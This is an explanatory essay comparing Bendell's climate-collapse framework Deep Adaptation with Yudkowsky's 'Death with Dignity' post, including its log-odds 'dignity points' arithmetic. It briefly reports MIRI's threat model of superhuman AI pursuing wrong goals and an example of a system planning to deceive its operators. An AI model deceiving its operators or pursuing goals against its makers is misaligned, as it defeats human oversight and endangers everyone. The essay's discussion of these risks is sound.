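# Deep Adaptation and MIRI's "Death with Dignity": Expecting Failure in the Climate and AI Risk Movements

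## What the two texts are and where they came from

Deep Adaptation is a framework for people who believe that climate change will cause their societies to collapse, or that the collapse has already begun. Jem Bendell, then a professor of sustainability leadership at the University of Cumbria in England, popularized it with a paper released on 27 July 2018. "Death with dignity" is Eliezer Yudkowsky's phrase for working to prevent a catastrophe from artificial intelligence without expecting to succeed. Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in the United States, made it famous with an online post of 1 April 2022.

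Both men wrote for colleagues who had spent years trying to avert a disaster, and told them that the effort was failing and that they should work differently as a result. Each recommended an acceptance stance, an attitude that treats failure as likely or certain and includes a view of how to act well anyway. People who take this stance may still try to avert the disaster.

### Bendell's paper

Bendell's field was corporate sustainability, the study and practice of getting businesses to do less damage to the environment. He had worked in it for more than twenty years, and his paper reads as though he had lost patience with it. In *Deep Adaptation*, Bendell (2018) recalls working for the environmental charity WWF on a plan for all British wood imports to come from sustainable forests by 1995. The target became "well-managed" forests by 2000, and then WWF quietly forgot its targets. In 2017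 he began a year away from his job and spent a couple of months of it reading climate science, which he had not reviewed since he was at Cambridge in 1994. He is not a climate scientist and does not present himself as one.

He asked whether people in his profession could still assume that humanity would slow climate change, or cope well enough to keep civilisation going, and concluded that they could not. The paper reviews the evidence on warming, ice, sea level, crops and methane, considers why environmental professionals avoid the subject, and ends with a short set of questions to help people talk about what to do next.

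In the revised edition of 2020, Bendell defined societal collapse as an uneven ending of the normal ways in which people find sustenance, shelter, security, pleasure, identity and meaning. "Uneven" means that it comes at different times and speeds in different places. He also separated collapse from worse outcomes, writing that he had chosen to read the evidence as pointing to inevitable collapse, probable catastrophe and possible human extinction.

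Bendell submitted the paper to the *Sustainability Accounting, Management and Policy Journal* (SAMPJ), where he had guest-edited an issue the year before. Two anonymous reviewers asked for major changes. Bendell published parts of their comments along with his reply to the editor, Carol Adams. One reviewer asked which scholarly literature the paper contributed to, found nothing new in it, and thought its language unsuitable for a journal. (Bendell had addressed readers directly about their own future hunger and fear of violence.) The other complained that he kept repeating that collapse was inevitable "as if that was a factual statement". This reviewer also asked what responsibility researchers have when they present a grim future as settled, since people who feel helpless may disengage.

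Bendell answered that the main requests were either impossible or inappropriate. He said he could not build on existing scholarship because management studies had none that started from collapse. His search of SAMPJ's full archive found no article containing the words "societal collapse". The inappropriate request, in his words, was not to "dishearten" readers. In the passage he quotes from the review, the reviewer raises that worry but gives no such instruction. Bendell still saw it as an example of the self-censorship he had described in the paper.

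He has always called this a rejection, although he describes something closer to a demand for heavy revision that he declined to meet. In his letter to Adams, dated 26 July 2018, he also stepped down from the journal's editorial team. The next day he released the paper as an occasional paper of the Institute for Leadership and Sustainability (IFLAS), which he had founded at Cumbria.

Scientists' Warning's *The faulty science, doomism, and flawed conclusions of Deep Adaptation* (2020) later attacked this route to publication, describing the paper as a blog post that followed a journal's rejection. Bendell replied that it was a university occasional paper, and that academics normally use such papers alongside peer-reviewed ones. He is right about the format, but IFLAS typically publishes occasional papers to collect comments before their authors submit them to a journal, and this one came out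 after the journal's reviewers had objected. The university's repository still files *Deep Adaptation* as an unpublished report.

None of this slowed the paper's spread. By February 2019, IFLAS (2019) reported more than 200,000 downloads, coverage in outlets from Bloomberg to *New York Magazine*, and admirers among the leaders of Extinction Rebellion, a civil-disobedience climate movement launched in Britain in 2018. Later counts differ. Bendell's revised edition reports more than half a million downloads in the first year, his critics at Scientists' Warning give over 450,000 after two years, and Bendell (2026), in *The Alarmists Were Right and That Matters Now More Than Ever*, cites a million. The total is safely in the hundreds of thousands, which is very unusual for a paper addressed to specialists in corporate sustainability.

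People who download the paper today may not be reading the version that first drew attention. In 2018 Bendell offered readers a chance to rethink their lives in the face of "an inevitable near-term social collapse". In the edition of 27 July 2020 he changed this to a collapse he believes to be inevitable, and added that the paper does not prove it. This addresses much of the second reviewer's complaint. He also acknowledged a wide field of scholarship on societal collapse outside management studies, which he had not known about in 2018, so he could have met the request he had called impossible by looking beyond his own discipline.

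### Yudkowsky, MIRI and the alignment problem

Yudkowsky founded MIRI, a nonprofit, in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It took its present name in 2013. For most of its history it worked on mathematics and computer science meant to make advanced AI safer. By July 2022 it had received over $14.7 million from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* entry.

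MIRI set out to solve AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers intend. This is difficult because engineers train modern systems by adjusting an enormous set of numbers until the system's behaviour scores well on some measure, rather than writing its goals down line by line. A system that scores well may have acquired the aim its makers wanted or a different aim that produces the same behaviour during training, and researchers cannot yet reliably tell which from the numbers. Yudkowsky expects the difference to show once a system becomes capable enough to act in situations far from anything in its training.

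*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a statement of MIRI's position that Yudkowsky co-wrote, explains why this could be fatal. It argues that AI progress will not stop at the human level, and that systems well beyond that level will very likely pursue goals, and very likely the wrong ones. It argues that building such systems would be lethally dangerous, and it predicts human extinction if researchers use anything like current methods.

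Yudkowsky wrote at the top of his April 2022 post that nobody was going to solve alignment in time and that humanity would not even try very hard. Since survival was out of reach, he wrote, people should aim to help humanity die with slightly more dignity.

In one of Yudkowsky's examples, research into the inner workings of AI systems leads someone at a company to warn that a new system might be planning to deceive its operators. The managers ask what they can do about it, and nobody knows. Because the warning is uncertain and competitors are close behind, the managers carry on, and everyone dies. Yudkowsky thought a world where someone gave that warning would still have died with more dignity than one where nobody had looked. He proposed measuring such contributions in "dignity points", a unit he tied to humanity's chances of survival.

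Most of the rest of the post consists of Yudkowsky's answers to imagined questions. The first question is whether dying with dignity means accepting death and not fighting a hopeless battle. He replied, "Don't be ridiculous," and said that this would do nothing for the chances of survival. In the same answer, he admitted that he had burned himself out to some degree and was taking some time off and trying a little less hard.

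Yudkowsky also predicted a different kind of failure from Bendell's. People can prepare for a societal collapse because some of them will survive it, but Yudkowsky was writing about the death of everyone, which would leave no one to adapt.

### Was it an April Fool's joke?

The post was dated April Fools' Day, which made people wonder whether it was serious, and Yudkowsky played on that doubt. His title, written like a press release, announced that MIRI had a new "Death with Dignity" strategy. In the last set of questions, an imagined reader asks whether the post is an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky answers, "Why, of course!" and then calls it a preview of what he might need to say later if matters became that desperate. The confused reader asks how to decide which version to believe, and Yudkowsky advises deciding only by working out what is true.

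A colleague at MIRI later commented that only the title and that last answer were jokes, and both Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, endorsed the comment. The title was funny, the colleague explained, because neither a belief that the odds are terrible nor a way of framing one's feelings about them is a strategy. The last answer was a joke because Yudkowsky half-pretended in it that everything before it had been one. The rest was an honest statement of his views, though some of the wording was loose, such as "0%" for the chance of survival.

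In the same comment, the colleague corrected some rumours about MIRI. It had not given up on reducing the risk, and it did not require its researchers to think in terms of dignity. Not all of them were as pessimistic as Yudkowsky. When the colleague had surveyed them a year earlier, only five replied, and they put the probability of disaster at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%.

Yudkowsky's earlier use of the phrase is also evidence against the joke theory. In September 2021, seven months before the post, he held an online question session with invited guests, which MIRI published that November as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, an AI with the broad abilities of a human mind.) One guest asked how he would reassign researchers if he were in charge of them. He said he did not know. He saw no way to win through hard work alone, so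 he thought the best course was to prepare for some unforeseen miracle, which in practice probably meant "Trying to die with more dignity on the mainline". The mainline was the course of events he thought most likely, and people who had prepared well for it would be better placed to use a miracle if one came. He was seriously answering a practical question, and his answer contains the central idea of the April post. He used the phrase or something close to it in several more published conversations that winter.

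The idea of Deep Adaptation also predated the paper. Bendell had proposed it in a keynote lecture about two years earlier, and community groups in Peterborough and Newcastle had already taken it up.

### Forecasting failure, giving up, and letting go

Readers of both texts tend to confuse three things that can each occur without the others: expecting to fail, giving up the goal, and no longer depending emotionally on success. A defence lawyer with a weak case may believe that her client will probably go to prison, but this doesn't commit her to any course of action. She may stop seeking an acquittal and negotiate a plea instead, as lawyers sometimes do even with cases they could have won. Or she may argue for acquittal as hard as ever but no longer need a win to stay motivated.

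Some early readers of both texts mistook expecting failure for giving up. A commenter on Jem Bendell's July 2018 release statement told another that people who hear there is no hope give up, "as you and Jem have", although Bendell's paper had called support for carbon cuts essential. A prominent reply to Yudkowsky's post protested that his framing was, on an emotional level, tantamount to giving up, although he had rejected giving up in the post's first answer.

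Bendell asks people to forecast failure, stop depending emotionally on success, and give up the goal of keeping present societies going, though he still wants them to cut emissions and reduce harm. Yudkowsky asks for the first two but wants people to keep working for survival.

### Timeline, 2018 to 2026

- July 2018: Bendell releases *Deep Adaptation* through IFLAS.
- July 2020: Scientists' Warning publishes its critique. Two weeks later Bendell releases his revised edition.
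- September 2021: Yudkowsky talks of dying "with more dignity" in the session that MIRI publishes in November.
- April 2022: Yudkowsky publishes the "Death with Dignity" post.
- April 2023: Bendell writes that he was wrong to call collapse inevitable, because it had already begun, in an article listed on Resilience's *Jem Bendell* page. His book *Breaking Together* comes out in May, and he then gives up his professorship.
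- August 2025: Bensinger and colleagues post *The Problem* to a public forum. MIRI has changed its strategy by this point, and they write that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert catastrophe. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, is due the following month.
- April 2026: Bendell (2026), in *The Deep Adaptation Framework*, extends his questions to six and dates the start of a global collapse to around 2015.
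- September 2026: Bendell defends a dozen climate claims from the 2018 paper, which he says have gone from contentious to near consensus.

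## The four questions of Deep Adaptation

Deep Adaptation offers questions for communities to discuss rather than a programme. Bendell wrote in 2018 that he could not map out specific policies, because doing so would assume that people could still manage a situation he thought was beyond their control. The original paper posed three questions, and he added a fourth in January 2019. He wanted the questions to help people continue talking about collapse. In *The 5Rs of Deep Adaptation*, Bendell (2025) recalls that these conversations kept ending when somebody said "we can't conclude that or we will have nothing to work towards".

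"Deep" distinguishes the idea from ordinary climate adaptation, the adjustments that governments and companies already make to a warmer world, such as irrigation, larger storm drains and flood defences. Bendell accepts these measures because they spare people harm for a while, but he rejects the assumption that present societies will carry on and need only cope with manageable disturbances. He also thinks the work is nearly all physical and does little to help people cope psychologically with the change. These are sweeping judgments about a field he had decided not to review, although he noted that a Google Scholar search for "climate adaptation" returned over 40,000 results.

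### The questions in order

**Resilience** is the question of what to keep. Bendell defines it as a society's capacity to adapt to changing circumstances and survive with the norms and behaviours it values. Many environmental organisations use the word for a system's ability to absorb a shock and continue developing. Bendell doubted that material progress would remain possible, so he borrowed the idea of resilience from psychology, where someone can recover from a serious illness by changing their priorities, without returning to how they were. A group answering the question has to separate what it values from the arrangements that currently provide it. In 2025 Bendell suggested keeping community, care, rights, solidarity and meaning, and letting go of conveniences that depend on unsustainable systems.

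**Relinquishment** is the question of what to let go of to avoid making matters worse. Bendell's examples are withdrawing from coastlines, shutting down vulnerable industrial facilities, and giving up expectations of certain kinds of consumption. The question also applies to beliefs, because a town that is sure the government will always rebuild its seafront will keep building houses there. In 2017 an environmental charity in Peterborough devoted a whole day of a festival to relinquishment, and Bendell thought this led to a more open conversation than resilience alone would have. This is the question in which he asks people to give up the goal of maintaining their present way of life.

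**Restoration** is the question of what to bring back. Bendell means things that societies lost when fossil fuels became cheap, such as seasonal diets, games that need no electricity, and neighbours who produce goods and help one another. He also includes rewilded land, which needs less management. Most of these would still be possible if power and long supply chains failed. But he did not think old skills would be enough. He wrote that people who want to live off the grid also need to ask how to make a drug like aspirin on a small scale.

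Bendell added **reconciliation** later, in response to readers who said the paper had woken them up and then called for anything that might stop collapse, however draconian. He did not want readers to draw that conclusion, and in *People need hope, Jem* (Bendell, 2019) he posed a fourth question: "What could I make peace with to lessen suffering?" He meant peace with one's own death and regrets, and peace between classes, generations, countries and religions. He feared that without it people would tear each other apart. In the 2020 edition, he wrote that the purpose was to avoid the harm people do when they act from suppressed panic. He is asking readers to stop depending emotionally on success, which they could do while still working hard to prevent a collapse.

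### An illustration: a coastal town

Bendell does not apply all four questions to a single example, so this one is invented. A town of 8,000 people has a chemical plant on low ground behind a sea wall. The plant employs 600 residents, and storms have flooded its yard twice in ten years.

Under an ordinary adaptation plan, the council would raise the wall, the company would move its electrical equipment upstairs and buy pumps, and both would rehearse an evacuation. If the plan succeeded, the works would still be open in thirty years and the town would look much as it does now.

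A Deep Adaptation meeting would start by asking residents what they most want to keep. They might name clean water, a clinic, and being able to stay near their families. The works matters because it pays for these things, so they would look for other ways to secure them. Under relinquishment, they would decide to close the works and leave the lowest streets. Under restoration, they would let the site return to salt marsh, which absorbs some of the force of the waves, and start growing food and repairing boats again. Reconciliation might be the hardest part, because the 600 workers would be angry with the neighbours who voted for closure, and some families would have to leave the houses where their parents died.

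A flood planner would recognise much of this, because ordinary adaptation sometimes includes retreat from the coast. Dagomar Degroot, an environmental historian at Georgetown University, told the environmental news site Grist that he expects a massive migration from American coasts within one or two centuries. He asked when that would count as a collapse and when it would count as resilient adaptation.

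The two plans differ most in how much outside help they assume the town will have. The people raising the wall expect the government to help pay for it, insurers to cover the works, and a hospital in the next city to stay open. The Deep Adaptation group expects some of that help to disappear, perhaps soon, so they want the tanks emptied while there are still lorries, engineers and a company to pay for the job. Closing the works would lose 600 jobs that, if the group is wrong, a better wall could have protected for decades, but if the council is wrong, the town will have a flooded chemical works and nobody to clean it up. Removing the most dangerous chemicals makes sense in either case, but closing the whole works makes sense only if collapse is fairly likely, and the four questions include no way to decide how likely it would have to be.

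### Despair, grief and new work

Before readers changed their work, Bendell wanted them to consider what would follow if his analysis were true, then allow themselves to grieve, and overcome enough of their fear to find meaning in new ways of living and acting.

The first step is to drop the assumption that society will continue. Bendell thought many environmentalists could not do this because their self-worth depended on that assumption. The second step leads through despair, which he considers useful. The journalist Alex Steffen had written in 2017 that despair is never helpful. Bendell answered that many old wisdom traditions give it a place, and that people who lose someone they love, or learn that they are dying, sometimes come to see themselves and the world differently, with despair as a necessary stage. He wanted people to go through it together. Those who accept his conclusions still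 have to live among people who don't, and he found that this stays disorienting for a long time.

Bendell did not want people to end up without any hope. In his 2019 essay, he criticised passive hope, in which people assume somebody else will fix things, and magical hope, in which they believe that hoping will itself change what happens. He had more respect for "active hope", in which people decide what they believe in and work towards it, but he thought it let them avoid asking whether their work could ever be enough to achieve the result they wanted.

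He preferred radical hope, an idea from the philosopher Jonathan Lear that he had learned about through the leadership scholar Jonathan Gosling. Lear studied how Native American leaders responded when the United States moved their peoples onto reservations and ended their way of life. Some chiefs tried to imagine what values their people would need in their new life. A people who had always shown courage in war, for instance, would have to work out what courage could mean without war. These chiefs trusted that a good life on the reservation was possible, and Lear called their hope radical because it aims at a "future goodness" that the people who hold it cannot yet understand.

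The comparison helps only people who already agree that collapse can't be prevented, because radical hope is a good answer to a loss that nobody can prevent. The chiefs faced a loss that a government was forcing on them, and a dying patient has a diagnosis, but Bendell's readers have only his forecast. In the 2020 edition, Bendell added that Indigenous peoples today should have support to fight such oppression, so that they are not forced to discover radical hope in the same way. He evidently thinks people should resist a loss while they still can. Climate campaigners who reject his forecast would say the same about collapse.

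The last step is to choose new work. Bendell gave up research on corporate sustainability and turned to leadership, political communication and local currencies. He warned fellow academics that they might have to leave a job or even a career. He said those who stayed should ask what they would want to know if they no longer believed in gradually fitting climate concerns into existing organisations.

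His evidence that people come through this well is mostly from his own teaching. After mature students had spent time together, celebrated their ancestors and enjoyed nature, he invited them to consider his full forecast, including possible human extinction. He reports that they did not become apathetic or depressed, but worried less about conforming and became more creative about what to do next.

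This is weak evidence. Bendell gives no number of students or measure of their mood, and he doesn't say how long he followed them. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether the students benefited from the forecast or from the company and time outdoors. He was also their teacher, and students may hesitate to tell a teacher that his course has made them miserable. His observation may well be accurate for a supportive class of adults, but most people who downloaded the paper read it without such a class. Elsewhere in the paper, Bendell criticises people for warning that talk of collapse breeds hopelessness without offering specific theory or evidence, and his own observation doesn't settle much by that standard either.

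Bendell has since become less sure that awakening to collapse turns out well. In a more recent blog post, he writes that it often inspires compassion, but he has had to accept that something quite different can happen, which might suppress people's "presence, service and creativity". He wonders whether this happened to him.

### Emissions cuts and "redundant" reform

Bendell still wanted people to cut emissions. In the conclusion to both editions, he calls ambitious work on reducing them, and on removing carbon from the air, "more critical than ever". He also estimated how much carbon farmland could store. The world uses about 3.5 billion hectares for pasture and fodder crops. If farmers carefully rotated livestock on a tenth of that land, and each hectare stored eight tons of carbon a year, as one study had found, the land would store 2.8 billion tons a year, about a quarter of the 11 billion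 tons that people were emitting annually. Applying one study's figure worldwide was optimistic.

In the conclusion, Bendell tells his readers, most of them reformists by profession, that the coming disruption makes the reformist approach to sustainable development "redundant".

The two statements are compatible if the first is about an aim and the second about a method. Bendell used "reformism" to mean small steps taken mainly through markets, such as switching light bulbs, trading carbon permits, and celebrating when a company publishes a sustainability report. A person can want deep cuts in emissions and believe that this approach has failed. He complained that the focus on consumers and markets had pushed aside political action and stronger government intervention.

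Other parts of Bendell's argument are harder to reconcile. None of the four questions is about emissions, and in 2019 he wrote that bold cuts were essential but "not the focus of Deep Adaptation". He also argued that recent data suggested changes in the climate "no longer correlate with the rate of anthropogenic carbon emissions". If so, cutting emissions would do little to slow those changes. In a reply to the writer Jeremy Lent, he said that future warming was not under human control, though people could reduce their contribution to it.

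Bendell supports continuing to cut emissions because nobody can fully know where the point of no return lies until they have passed it. This is a good reason, but it counts against his own forecast. If people cannot tell whether it is too late to save their societies, they cannot know that collapse is inevitable. Bendell can reply that some collapse is certain but its severity is not, so every ton of carbon still matters. He suggests this in his 2019 essay, where he writes that people can no longer stop disruptive climate change but might be able to slow it. A sustainability manager who accepted all this would still want to know which emissions work to do instead of her present job, but Bendell left his recommendations for managers and policymakers "for another outlet".

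### The wording of 2018 and 2020

Bendell called the 2020 revision a light edit. He kept the paper's structure but weakened several claims that supported his forecast, and he admitted that the paper does not prove collapse is inevitable.

| Subject | 2018 edition | 2020 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Premise of the framework | Collapse "is now inevitable" | Collapse "is now likely, inevitable or already unfolding" |
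| Expected climate change | "disruptive and uncontrollable" | "disruptive and probably uncontrollable" |
| Peter Wadhams's estimate of the warming from an ice-free Arctic | "In itself" makes official climate calculations redundant | Would do so "if correct"; some scientists expect less warming |
| How Bendell describes his forecast | A conclusion from recent climate studies | "my personal conclusion" |

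He also removed a passage that used figures from the website *Arctic News* to suggest that methane was escaping from the sea floor. He cut a claim that the carbon dioxide already in the air should produce more than 5°C of warming.

Bendell explained that a proof would need more discussion of complex social, economic, political and cultural processes, on which he had formed a view but not published it. This leaves a large gap in the argument. The paper reviews evidence that the climate is changing dangerously, but a society can suffer terrible harvests without collapsing, depending on its government, its trade and how its people treat each other. Readers of either edition have to take the step from climate change to collapse on trust. Bendell added that scholars of collapse consider any such proof futile for systems this complex. That may be right, but it would also rule out proving that collapse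 is inevitable.

In both editions, Bendell says he has "chosen to interpret the information" as indicating inevitable collapse. Just before this, he says that people pick a scenario according to the story they are choosing to live with, whatever the data might suggest, and that nobody is immune to this. So even in 2018, he described inevitability partly as a decision about how to live.

He also kept a forecast that societies would suffer disruptions to their basic functioning "within less than ten years", including malnutrition and war, and that rich countries would not escape. Some readers took this to mean collapse by 2028. Bendell (2023), in *I was wrong to conclude collapse is inevitable…*, denied saying so, and the sentence refers only to disruptions. But the mistake was easy to make because he had called the collapse "near-term" without giving it a date.

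The new premise makes the framework easier to defend. Someone who puts the chance of collapse at one in three has no reason to accept the 2018 version, but might still find it sensible to discuss what to keep and what to let go.

### Collapse as something already under way

Bendell's next change went in the other direction. In early 2021 he began two years of research with a small team, which led him to announce in April 2023 that collapse had already begun when he was writing the paper. He accepted the criticism that he had not properly defined collapse or said what would collapse. He now described collapse as a process, and said the word was reasonable because the changes already observed appeared irreversible.

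At the launch of his book that summer, Bendell said that most modern societies still function on the surface but are in the early stages of collapse (*breaking together for free and my launch speech*, Bendell, 2023). He dated the start of the decline to before 2015. According to Grist, he based this on measurements of quality of life, which had risen for years and then began to level off or fall. He also predicted in the book that industrial consumer lifestyles will probably have vanished in most countries by the end of this decade, but he told Grist that he now wishes he had not given a time frame.

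Although this sounds bleaker than the 2018 paper, the collapse Bendell describes has become milder. In 2018 he told readers that their taps would run dry and that they would fear being violently killed before they starved. By April 2026, he was writing that most people will experience collapse as a rising cost of living, and that it may take a long time to unfold. He now counts a decline as collapse if the society cannot return to its previous state, which is hard to judge while the decline continues. He notes, for example, that some indicators in the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure of health, education and income, have recently improved slightly in much of Africa and Latin America. He regards this as an easing within a longer decline, but it might be a recovery, and he does not say how long an improvement would have to last to change his mind. Degroot told Grist that there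 is little evidence of a collapse in the sense most people have in mind, a massive and abrupt fall in population.

Thinking of collapse as a slow process is more useful in practice. Bendell now thinks that people who imagine it as a sudden event may put off acting until it arrives. If collapse has already started and will last for decades, they have reason to act now, but not to put the rest of their lives on hold.

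His politics also changed. Bendell (2023), in *Breaking Together*, calls his position ecolibertarian and warns that authoritarian rule imposed in panic could do as much damage as the environmental crisis. One of his examples is Sri Lanka, where the government banned artificial fertilisers overnight and left people struggling to feed their families. In the book he added a fifth question, reclamation, about what people can take back from the systems that dominate their lives. This added resistance to a framework that had included little about power. He later explained that some people who had accepted collapse still depended so much on those systems that they missed chances to resist the harm the systems do.

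At the same time, Bendell asks for less attachment to results. In *Staying Curious During Collapse* (2024), he writes that he is still learning to explore reality and communicate about it "without expecting an outcome". He had hoped people's understanding would progress, but found that pointing critics to more data did not change their minds.

The sixth question, regeneration, is what or whom people can nurture out of love for life. Bendell proposed it in his essay *Let's Look Down*, where he argued that restoring living systems should be a core part of the response to climate change, alongside emissions cuts. The question brings the framework closer to mitigation than the original questions did. In April 2026 he declared the set of six complete, but *The Four "R's*, the page for newcomers to the Deep Adaptation Forum, which he founded, still lists four.

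## How Yudkowsky's post measures dignity

Yudkowsky thought colleagues who shared his forecast might find it hard to keep working, because when the odds are very low, even a great achievement seems to change nothing. If humanity's chance of survival is one in a thousand, a researcher who doubles it has done something remarkable, but the chance rounds to 0% both before and after. He proposed measuring progress in a unit that stays the same size however bad the odds are.

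He had already described the problem in 2017 in MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a dialogue in which an investor named Amber asks a security expert named Coral to advise a company that is building drones to buy and sell goods in poor countries. The head of the company doesn't take security seriously. Amber pleads that raising the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10% would still be very valuable. Coral answers that effort multiplies the odds rather than adding percentage points. The odds against this project might start at 1,000,000 to 1, and tactful advice might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to 1. Rounded to one decimal place, the chance of success would still be 0.0%. She says that if the chance were already 15%, it could make sense to look for ways to raise it to 30% or 80%.

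Coral advised Amber to "give up on what can't be salvaged". In 2022 Yudkowsky used the same reasoning about odds to argue for carrying on. The conclusions differ because Amber can try to get a safer drone company started instead, while people trying to prevent human extinction can't switch to saving a different humanity.

### Odds, bits and dignity points

The odds of success are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so a 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4. The log odds are the logarithm of that ratio, and a logarithm in base 2 gives them in bits. If p is humanity's probability of survival, the log odds L are:

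L = log₂(p / (1 − p))

A 50% chance of survival gives odds of 1 and log odds of zero. Doubling the odds adds one bit, and halving them subtracts one. At a 0.1% chance, the odds are 1 to 999 and the log odds are about −9.96. At 0.2%, the odds are 2 to 998 and the log odds are about −8.96. A researcher who moves humanity from 0.1% to 0.2% has added about one bit of what Yudkowsky calls dignity. The measure only works if the starting chance is above zero, because at zero the log odds are minus infinity and doubling the odds doesn't change them.

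Yudkowsky added that anyone who earns humanity one dignity point dies with a hundred of their own. The exchange rate is a joke, but he meant it to let people take pride in a small contribution even though he expected humanity as a whole to do very badly.

Small contributions can also add up. Suppose ten groups each double the odds of survival, starting from a 0.1% chance. Together they multiply the odds by 1,024, which raises the chance to about 51%. The first group adds a tenth of a percentage point and the tenth adds almost 17 points. Anyone counting in percentage points would give the tenth group about 170 times as much credit as the first, although both doubled the odds and the tenth added more only because it came after the other nine.

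The sum is correct only if every group doubles the odds. Two groups that discover the same warning sign would not each double them, and some work may be useless unless another project also succeeds. An imagined reader in the post asks whether humanity would survive with enough bits. Yudkowsky agrees that it would, but tells the reader not to get their hopes up. He expected a handful of projects to add a few bits, more bad news to arrive, and everyone to die.

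The unit also appealed to Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who is much more hopeful than Yudkowsky. He commented that he disagreed with most of the post's factual claims and disliked most of its words, but liked valuing actions by log odds. He imagined a breakthrough that cut his own estimate of the risk of doom from 20% to 10%, and Yudkowsky's from 99% to 98%. Christiano would think the breakthrough had halved the risk, while Yudkowsky would think it had removed about a hundredth of it. In log odds, however, Christiano's estimate of survival rises by about 1.2 bits and Yudkowsky's by about 1.0, so they roughly agree about how much the breakthrough helped even though they still disagree about how bad the situation is.

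Another reader compared this to picking a combination lock in the dark. Learning the first digit is about 3.3 bits of progress, because it makes a guess at the full combination ten times as likely to be right. Two people can agree on this even if one thinks the lock has three dials and the other thinks it has ten.

Another comment gave a mathematical reason to expect optimists and pessimists to agree on how much an improvement is worth. Suppose humanity survives if the quality of alignment research passes a threshold T, and the quality researchers will reach is uncertain. If that quality follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with average m and spread s, the natural logarithm of the odds of survival is (m − T)/s. Raising the average by one unit adds 1/s to the log odds, whatever the threshold is. Under a normal distribution, which has thinner tails, the same improvement adds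 more to the log odds the further m is below T, so optimists and pessimists would value it differently.

### Why he fought hardest near 50%

One bit always doubles the odds, but the amount of probability it buys varies a great deal.

| Chance of survival | Log odds (bits) | Chance after one more bit | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −9.96 | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1% | −6.63 | 2.0% | 1.0 |
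| 10% | −3.17 | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 0 | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 3.17 | 94.7% | 4.7 |
| 99% | 6.63 | 99.5% | 0.5 |

A graph of the chance of survival against the log odds is an S-shaped curve, which Yudkowsky calls the logistic success curve. It is nearly flat at both ends and steepest in the middle. To find its slope, differentiate the log odds with respect to p:

dL/dp = 1 / (p(1 − p) ln 2)

Inverting this gives the probability gained per bit:

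dp/dL = p(1 − p) ln 2

The product p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half. At that point the curve rises at a rate of about 17 percentage points per bit. At 0.1% the rate is about 0.07 points per bit, roughly 250 times lower. (A whole bit gains slightly more than this, 0.1 points, because the curve steepens on the way up.)

Yudkowsky used the curve to explain his own burnout. He wrote that he had fought hardest when the chance of survival seemed around 50%, on the steep part of the curve, and that he had borrowed against his future to do it. He called this a deliberate choice and did not regret it. Now that he thought humanity was at the bottom of the curve, he felt he had already earned a lot of dignity and could be a little kind to himself.

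The slope makes this a reasonable decision. Suppose an exhausting extra month of work adds a tenth of a bit. If the chance of survival is 50%, the month raises it by about 1.7 percentage points, which might be worth damaging one's health for. If the chance is 0.1%, the month raises it by less than a hundredth of a point. But the month adds the same tenth of a bit in both cases, so somebody who cared only about dignity points would have no reason to slow down. Yudkowsky evidently still cared about probability when he decided how far to exhaust himself. A colleague at MIRI similarly wrote that people may need more days off when a project looks dire than when it looks hopeful.

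### What a dignity point is worth

The log odds of survival rise whenever the probability of survival rises, so a researcher who knows how each of two projects would change that probability will rank them the same way by bits as by probability.

Maximising the chance of survival and maximising average log odds can lead to different choices when outcomes are uncertain, as one commenter showed. One project might leave humanity with either a 0.1% or a 1% chance of survival, each equally likely, while another would leave it with exactly 0.5%. The first project is better, because its overall chance of survival is 0.55%. But its average log odds are about −8.3 bits, against −7.6 for the second, so someone maximising average bits would choose the worse project.

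The same error would give people a reason to avoid learning the truth. Someone who puts the chance at 0.55%, and could find out whether it is 0.1% or 1%, should expect to lose about 0.8 bits by finding out, even though doing so endangers no one. This would defeat the purpose of the post, since Yudkowsky wanted people to face their situation.

Yudkowsky defended the unit by comparing it to a gambler's money. A gambler who expects many more bets should refuse a 51% chance of doubling his money if the other 49% would bankrupt him, because he would have nothing left for later bets. He does better by staking a fraction each time. Yudkowsky thought people on the flat bottom of the success curve were in a similar position, since they could expect more chances to multiply their odds of survival, but no single chance to raise the probability of survival much. He wrote that they should aim for dignity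 only in the short term, until they are off the flat part of the curve, and for the probability of survival itself over the long term. That makes the unit a rule of thumb, which people should drop when it conflicts with maximizing the probability of survival.

The number of bits also does not determine whether the work is worth doing. Raising the chance of survival from one in a thousand to two in a thousand adds one bit, as does raising it from one in a trillion to two in a trillion. With eight billion lives at stake, the first improvement saves eight million lives in expectation, while the second saves less than a hundredth of a life.

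Readers of the post could not tell where between these extremes Yudkowsky stood. The same colleague wrote that one in a billion seemed far too low, and that he wouldn't believe Yudkowsky if Yudkowsky gave that figure. One in 100,000 was well below the colleague's own estimate but did not seem absurd to him. Doubling a one-in-100,000 chance of survival would still save 80,000 lives in expectation.

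In *On expected utility, part 2*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that a bet can be worth taking even if it will probably fail. Suppose a person can either save one life for certain or flip a coin and save five people if it lands heads. Carlsmith would flip the coin. He would also give up saving five people for certain to flip a coin that could save fifteen. Anyone who accepts both trades, he says, should accept them in a row. That means giving up one certain life for a 25% chance of saving fifteen, even though they will probably save nobody.

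Ten coin flips would bring the chance down to about one in a thousand, and the argument still works if the number of lives grows fast enough at each step. Few people would accept it however small the chance became, and Yudkowsky himself has rejected arguments that multiply tiny probabilities by enormous stakes. His colleague gave the extreme example of a chance so small that writing out the number would take more digits than there are atoms in the universe. Multiplying that chance by five would add 2.3 bits, the same gain as from Coral's advice to the drone company, but the colleague thought it would obviously not be worth anyone's hard work. He also thought that a one-in-a-hundred chance was far too high for humanity to give up on.

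Another researcher in the discussion would not trade a large part of present life for an astronomically small improvement in the future. This researcher might have left alignment research if Yudkowsky's odds were right. The two disagree about what people owe to the future, and measuring the chances in bits would not resolve that.

### The rules and his reasons for them

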